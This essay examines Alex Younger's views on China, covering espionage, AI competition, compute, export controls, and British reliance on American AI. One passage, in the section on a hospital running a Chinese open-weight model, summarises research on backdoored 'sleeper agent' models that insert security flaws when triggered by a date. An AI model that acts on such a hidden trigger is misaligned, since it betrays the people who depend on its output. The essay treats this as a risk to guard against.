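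The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the balloon did carry commercially available American equipment. Washington tightened its chip controls in October, but it had introduced them a year earlier and justified them by the military uses of advanced computing. Technology diverged further, as Younger expected, though the balloon probably contributed little to this.

His wider claim about espionage has better support. On 30 September 2026 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, issued a public Espionage Alert about the China General Technology Research Institute. MI5 said the institute had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, and that its main purpose was to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy. AsiaOne reported that more than 100 academics based in Britain had contributed to projects the institute funded, on subjects including AI, cyber security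 and steganography (hiding messages inside other material).

MI5 said many of the academics had acted in good faith, but anyone who carried on now risked prosecution under the National Security Act 2023. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated".

The alert matters for Younger's claim because it describes a method that involves no theft. Academics chose to do the research, and the institute paid for it. In 2025 MI5 had also warned of fake job advertisements and of Chinese agents who approached members of Parliament while posing as headhunters. These cases fit "by any means" quite well, but they are one side's account, and the public cannot inspect the intelligence behind them.

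In June 2026 a judge jailed two men, one of them a British immigration officer, for spying on pro-democracy dissidents in Britain. They had acted for Hong Kong and ultimately for China, according to AsiaOne's *2 men jailed in Britain for spying for China* (2026). Li (2026), in *Chinese embassy in UK decries jailing of 2 Hongkongers for spying*, reported that the men were sentenced to eight and ten years and that the embassy called the case "slander and suppression against Chinese citizens". The convictions support the claim that China spies in Britain, but they have no bearing on claims of technology theft.

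When the head of MI5 repeated his warnings in October, the Chinese embassy called them "malicious slander", according to Global Times' *Chinese embassy rejects MI5 head‘s claims* (2026). Beijing denies nearly every accusation of this kind, so outsiders can learn little about a particular accusation from its denial.

### What Younger told Parliament in 2025

On 21 January 2025, the month he joined Datenna's advisory board, Younger gave evidence to MPs about hostile acts short of war. Most of his evidence concerned Russia, but the transcript, the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Defence in the Grey Zone* (2025), also contains his most careful public account of how China differs.

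Younger said Russia believed it was at war with Britain, but the Chinese "do not conceive of themselves as being at war with us". He said they wanted their country to rise and pursue its interests unhindered, which he called "fundamentally a domestic-oriented agenda", though with global effects because of China's size. He saw China using its full range of methods, including subversion and cyber attacks, against Taiwan, but saw no sign that it was treating Britain the same way.

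This account is calmer than "the generational threat" but compatible with it. The committee's chairman quoted a German intelligence chief as saying "Russia is the storm, China is climate change", and Younger agreed that China was the chronic issue. He said there was "a systematic competition" over whether an autocracy could get rich and become the equal of the United States, and that the result would affect his children's lives.

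If China's aims are mainly domestic, it should be easier to agree on rules of coexistence with China than with a state that thinks it is at war. But Beijing considers Taiwan a domestic matter, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so China gaining control of the island would quickly become a problem for everyone who buys those chips.

Younger, who had asked about Chinese ownership of 5G in 2018, now asked "who owns the global commons of hardware and software", and whether an autocracy like China or open societies would run the digital world. He thought the contest was "wide open", and said that Britain's security in a generation's time would depend on keeping a technological edge. He also said, without naming a culprit, that the daily theft of intellectual property was causing a "drip, drip loss of strategic advantage". Asked about undersea cables, he extended his answer to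 supply chains in general and warned that making them resilient would cost money.

Younger thought long-term planning gave autocracies "spectacular advantages" in technology, but he also considered these regimes fragile because they have no peaceful way to transfer power. He said Xi's third term had made the succession in China more fraught. Yet he advised MPs not to plan on such regimes collapsing. That advice supports the case for coexistence, because a government that expects its rival to collapse has little reason to negotiate lasting rules with it.

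### Crisis hotlines for AI

On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the current Chief of MI6, proposed specific rules in a speech at the Doha Forum, a diplomatic conference in Qatar. She said that Britain and China "need not agree on everything" but could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing AI systems and keeping humans in control. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) quotes her as saying of the two countries, "We can, and we must, talk to each other".

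Metreweli's reasoning was similar to Younger's, though the idea of hotlines between rivals is much older than either speech. She still regarded China as a security challenge, according to Europeans TODAY's *Why MI6’s chief wants to talk to China about AI risks* (2026). But AsiaOne's *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026) quotes her as saying that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere", so no country could make the technology safe alone. Younger had hoped that global problems of this kind would force statesmanship. The official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, adds a practical reason for optimism, as she had found in quiet channels that adversaries were "often just as concerned" by the changes in the world.

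She announced no agreement or timetable. China and Britain had both backed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, but it set up no hotline. Low trust also affects how each side interprets the other's proposals. When Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed in September 2026 that development of the most advanced AI be slowed, the state-backed Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China State Newspaper Blasts Anthropic’s Calls to Slow AI* (2026).

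A hotline requires less trust than most agreements, because neither side has to reveal its secrets or believe everything it hears, but it works only if someone answers. On the day the US shot down the Chinese balloon in 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call with China's defence minister, and Beijing declined.

Testing would be harder to agree on. Metreweli asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to let independent evaluators examine their most advanced models before release. Such testing is most urgent for open-weight models, because anyone with enough computing power can download and run them, and their developers cannot take them back. Tests could prevent harm, while a hotline would help governments only after it had begun. But either Chinese companies would have to show outsiders their best unreleased work, or Western governments would have to accept the results of Chinese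 tests.

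## Artificial intelligence, data and staying at the cutting edge

Younger made two arguments about China and emerging technologies. In 2018 he argued that China could use data more freely than Britain, but he hardly returned to this point. The other argument, that the West would become less safe if it lost its technological lead, became the main theme of his later interviews.

### Remarks from 2018 to 2025

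The Irish Times reported that, after his remark at St Andrews about China's "different legal and ethical framework", Younger said the Chinese could use data sets "on a scale that we can only dream of". Sengupta wrote that Younger had taken particular interest in Xi Jinping's ambition to dominate fields such as AI, synthetic biology and genetics. The prediction that China might succeed comes from Brown, who was paraphrasing a Reuters report and did not quote Younger. In his prepared speech, which was more hopeful, Younger told liberal democracies to approach the contest "with confidence, as the originators of this technology".

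After the Munich briefing in February 2019, the American security site HSToday listed a new "arms race" in AI and quantum computing among the threats facing Britain. It put the phrase in quotation marks without attributing it to Younger, so the wording may be the reporter's.

Younger told Time in 2020 that future security would lie in "mastery of the key emerging technologies", and named AI, quantum technology and synthetic biology. "We invented all of these things", he said, and warned that the West's security would get worse if it fell behind in them, whatever other policies it followed.

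He went further in 2021, in The Record's *Former MI6 chief Sir Alex Younger on why "intelligence is fundamental" to cybersecurity*. He said that innovating faster than potential adversaries had "kept us safe for centuries", and he called falling behind the ultimate threat to Western security. The Record belongs to Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on cyber threats and was appointing Younger to its board at the time.

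By February 2024 he was "a marginal optimist" about AI in cyber security, according to The Currency's *Cybersecurity failures pose a real threat to Ireland's FDI success*. He expected AI to help attackers first and create new weaknesses as organisations adopted it, but to make hacking harder once it matured.

That November he appeared on a Financial Times podcast, Rachman's *Can Britain's ties with the US survive a second Trump presidency?* (2024). He said the question that would most influence the next generation was "who runs the digital world, China or the West", and that losing the West's edge in innovation would be "a disaster". He also said he was "not a decoupler". His top concern was China replacing parts of Britain's critical infrastructure.

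Younger told Rachman that the decision to remove Huawei was correct and that American pressure had been justified. But he said removal was only half of what Britain needed, because nobody had worked out how to produce good alternatives. He said he had been involved in the decision but did not say what he had advised. Two months later he made the same case to MPs for a technological edge.

### From weak data limits to an advantage in AI

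In 2018, Younger said that Chinese law and ethics restrict the use of data less than Britain's do, and that China can therefore use much larger data sets. His remarks did not include two further claims needed to conclude that China will lead in AI: that more data makes better AI, and that the data China can collect is the kind AI developers need.

The claim about law is right for the Chinese state but less clear for companies. China passed a Personal Information Protection Law in 2021 that restricts what companies may do with personal data but leaves the state wide powers. American technology companies also hold enormous data sets on users in most of the world. Britain's agencies analyse data in bulk under warrant, and Younger called the lawful use of such data "a golden opportunity".

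The rest of the argument works well for surveillance technology. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese facial-recognition companies whose police contracts gave them access to more government data went on to produce more commercial software than those whose contracts gave them less. Younger's remark suggests this mechanism, which was already at work when he spoke.

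The argument is weaker for the language models that have driven most progress in AI since 2022. Their developers rely mainly on public text and code, and increasingly on mathematical and programming exercises whose answers a computer can check. Millions of hours of street-camera footage do little to improve a model's reasoning. Far more of the public web is in English than in Chinese, and Beijing's censorship rules limit the data Chinese developers can use.

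Data also needs computing power. The computation required to train a language model is roughly

6 × parameters × tokens,

where parameters are the model's adjustable numbers and tokens are the fragments of text it processes. Suppose a laboratory has enough chips to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. If it obtains ten times as much text but no more chips, it can use all the text only by shrinking the model to 10 billion parameters. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best results come from increasing both together. Ten times the computation would then call for only about three times the text.

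Better algorithms can make up for some of the shortage. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models. It had built R1 on an earlier model that used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cut the computation to about an eighteenth. DeepSeek trained the earlier model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. But the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

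The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the strongest public models are still American, while the best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind them. If loose data rules were decisive, China should be ahead. The gap fits a shortage of chips better, though its small size means chips are not decisive either.

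Genetics is a harder case because researchers do need large amounts of personal data. Yet UK Biobank has collected genetic and medical data from half a million people with their consent. Britain's stricter rules make collecting such data more difficult but not impossible, and public trust makes people more willing to take part.

### Export controls in late 2026

Both governments tightened their controls on AI in the autumn after Younger's death. The American rules concentrate on chips. From 19 November 2026, companies need a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese laboratories had been using Nvidia's chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

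*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, one of the leading Chinese laboratories, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access entirely. The figure is only a rough guide, because a company facing new restrictions has reasons to exaggerate or play down their effect, but it does suggest that computing power is a tighter limit than data.

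China's proposal of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would restrict the deployment of listed models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Younger had spoken of the daily theft of Western intellectual property, but the proposal suggests that by 2026 Beijing thought it also had AI know-how of its own to protect. This supports his view of China as a serious competitor.

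### Does security depend on the cutting edge?

Younger argued to Time that the West invented the decisive technologies, that its security depends on mastering them, and that no other policy can make up for losing its place at the cutting edge.

The claim about invention is broadly true, but inventing a technology offers little protection against being overtaken. China invented gunpowder, yet British ships with better guns defeated China in the First Opium War. Younger himself told The Record that British codebreakers had invented the first computer at Bletchley Park, but American companies came to dominate the computer industry. The history gives the West some reason for confidence, and Younger used it that way in 2018, but the argument would be no weaker without it.

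The strength of Younger's argument depends largely on who "we" are. He usually spoke of the West or of liberal democracies, and the argument is plausible for them because the United States still leads in AI. But he also told MPs that "real security in this country" depended on "our technological edge", and Britain on its own does not lead in the most advanced models. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google has owned the company since 2014, so an American parent decides how to use what its British researchers invent. Britain therefore has the edge Younger described only if an allied lead counts, in which case its security depends on the alliance as much as on the technology.

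Invention may also matter less than use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argued in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that states gain most from general-purpose technologies by spreading them through the whole economy. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemistry, but the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained many ordinary engineers to use new machinery. The University of Cambridge's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025) makes the related point, about Britain, that a country cannot "bank" AI capabilities for later, because they improve through use. Younger partly accepted this, telling the House of Commons Defence Committee that Britain was unlikely to get the full benefit of AI in defence without skilled people, and that the market was not supplying them.

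His claim that nothing else matters is too strong, and quantum computing is a counterexample. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects communications today. If China built one first and Britain had done nothing, Chinese agencies could read a great deal of British traffic, including messages they had intercepted and stored years earlier. But mathematicians have designed encryption intended to resist such machines, and in 2025 the NCSC advised organisations to finish moving to it by 2035. A country that moves in time gains protection whoever builds the computer, although the new encryption cannot protect messages that an adversary has already copied.

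A follower can therefore be fairly secure if it adopts defences early and has strong allies. Younger praised Finland's culture of resilience to the same committee, and Finland does not lead in the most advanced AI. In cyber security, though, even a short lead can be dangerous. An attacker whose model finds a flaw in widely used software months before anyone else's can break into thousands of systems before the defenders know what to repair. Younger's argument is strongest for contests like this, where one side can do lasting harm before the other catches up.

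Younger also told Time he expected a secure future if the West could innovate. Metreweli has been more cautious. In her first public speech as Chief, quoted by The National (2025), she said the century's defining challenge was "not simply who wields the most powerful technologies" but who guides them most wisely. In Doha a year later, she called for mechanisms to stop AI's capabilities growing beyond human control, according to The Straits Times' *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026). A Western lead would not protect anyone from a Western system that its developers could not control, and a race for that lead could leave developers less time to test their systems.

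### A Chinese model on British servers

Younger's 2018 question about ownership has a different answer for AI than for 5G. For example, a British hospital that wants a language model to summarise patients' notes could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers, or pay to use an American company's model over the internet. Younger did not make this comparison himself.

| Risk | Chinese open-weight model on the hospital's servers | American model over the internet |
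|---|---|---|
| The supplier cuts off the service | It cannot stop the hospital's copy, but may withhold later versions | It can do so at once |
| The supplier changes the model | Only if the hospital installs a new version | It can do so without warning |
| Patients' data reach the supplier | No, if the servers have no outside connection | Yes, subject to the contract |
| The model has hidden faults | Possible and hard to detect | Possible and hard to detect, with less reason to suspect an ally |
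| A foreign state gives orders | China could do so before release | The United States could do so at any time |

The hospital does not fully own either model, though the licence for an open-weight model usually lets it keep and modify its copy. It runs the Chinese model itself, while the American company runs the other. Chinese law still applies to the developer, but the developer cannot switch off a copy on a disconnected server in Leeds, even if Beijing orders it to. Huawei's 5G customers were in nearly the opposite position, because they needed its updates and spare parts for years.

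Hidden behaviour is the main danger of the Chinese model. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The engineers at Banbury could at least read Huawei's source code, but nobody can yet reliably find such a trigger among a model's billions of parameters. Problems can also arise without a plot, because Chinese developers must follow censorship rules that can distort a model's answers about subjects such as Taiwan, and carelessness can leave a model easy for attackers to manipulate.

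How much a hidden fault matters depends on what the model is allowed to do. If it only drafts summaries that a doctor checks, a fault might cause a bad summary. If it can write software for the hospital or send messages outside, the same fault might let an intruder in. The hospital should worry more about the American model if the service has to keep running through a political dispute. Buying from two or three American companies would protect the hospital if one failed, but not if Washington ordered all of them to stop.

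For summaries alone, the Chinese model on isolated servers is arguably the safer of the two, despite its origin. An open-weight model from an American or European developer, run on the same servers, would largely avoid both problems if it were good enough. The Chinese model also becomes a worse choice over time. China's draft controls exempt what is already public, but if developers stopped publishing new versions, the hospital would be left with an ageing copy.

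### British AI sovereignty and reliance on American companies

AI sovereignty usually means a country's ability to develop, control and govern AI according to its own priorities. The British debate is largely about American companies. The University of Cambridge brief says that £2 billion of public investment in AI sits alongside "deepening dependencies on foreign AI systems". The government has signed non-binding agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, and when it made a technology deal with Washington in September 2025, Microsoft promised £22 billion and Google £5 billion. The brief warns that foreign control of AI allows disruption "remotely and instantly", and asks whether this all amounts to sovereignty or "managed dependence". It recommends that the government buy more from British AI companies, support open-source models and ask its American partners to share knowledge as well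 as access.

As Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall called for a "decisive shift" towards British investment, according to RUSI. Without it, she said, Britain could be left at the technology's "mercy and whim". She wanted to keep a close relationship with the United States while working more with other middle powers.

Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, was less concerned with where technology comes from. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The U.K.’s top spy says the window to stay ahead of China* that in May 2026 she warned of a "narrowing window" for Britain and its allies to stay ahead and called China "a science and tech superpower". But she thought banning foreign IT infrastructure did not work. She said sovereignty did not have to mean "made in the U.K.", provided the country managed its supply chains, dependencies and data carefully. Younger took a similar position in Munich, where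 he wanted quality and a diversity of suppliers.

In these interviews and his evidence to MPs, Younger did not address whether Britain relied too heavily on American AI. He came closest when he told Rachman on the Financial Times podcast that the power of American technology platforms was "not sustainable". He had also complained to The Currency that these companies profited from social discord. Both remarks were about the companies' power and conduct, not about what would happen if they withdrew their services. In 2021 he had dismissed disputes between the United States and Europe over "tech sovereignty" as slightly fruitless, because they divided the West's response to China.

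Younger told The Record that the most important thing for critical infrastructure was to avoid dependence on "a country that doesn't share your values". In 2021 he clearly had China in mind. But on the podcast he said President Trump believed in a world where big powers settle the affairs of small ones. He said Xi and Putin held the same view, and that it was against Britain's interests. Younger still valued the alliance highly and thought Britain very unlikely to give up its intelligence partnership with the United States. But if dependence on a foreign supplier is acceptable only when values are shared, his description of Trump weakens the case for relying on American AI without an alternative.
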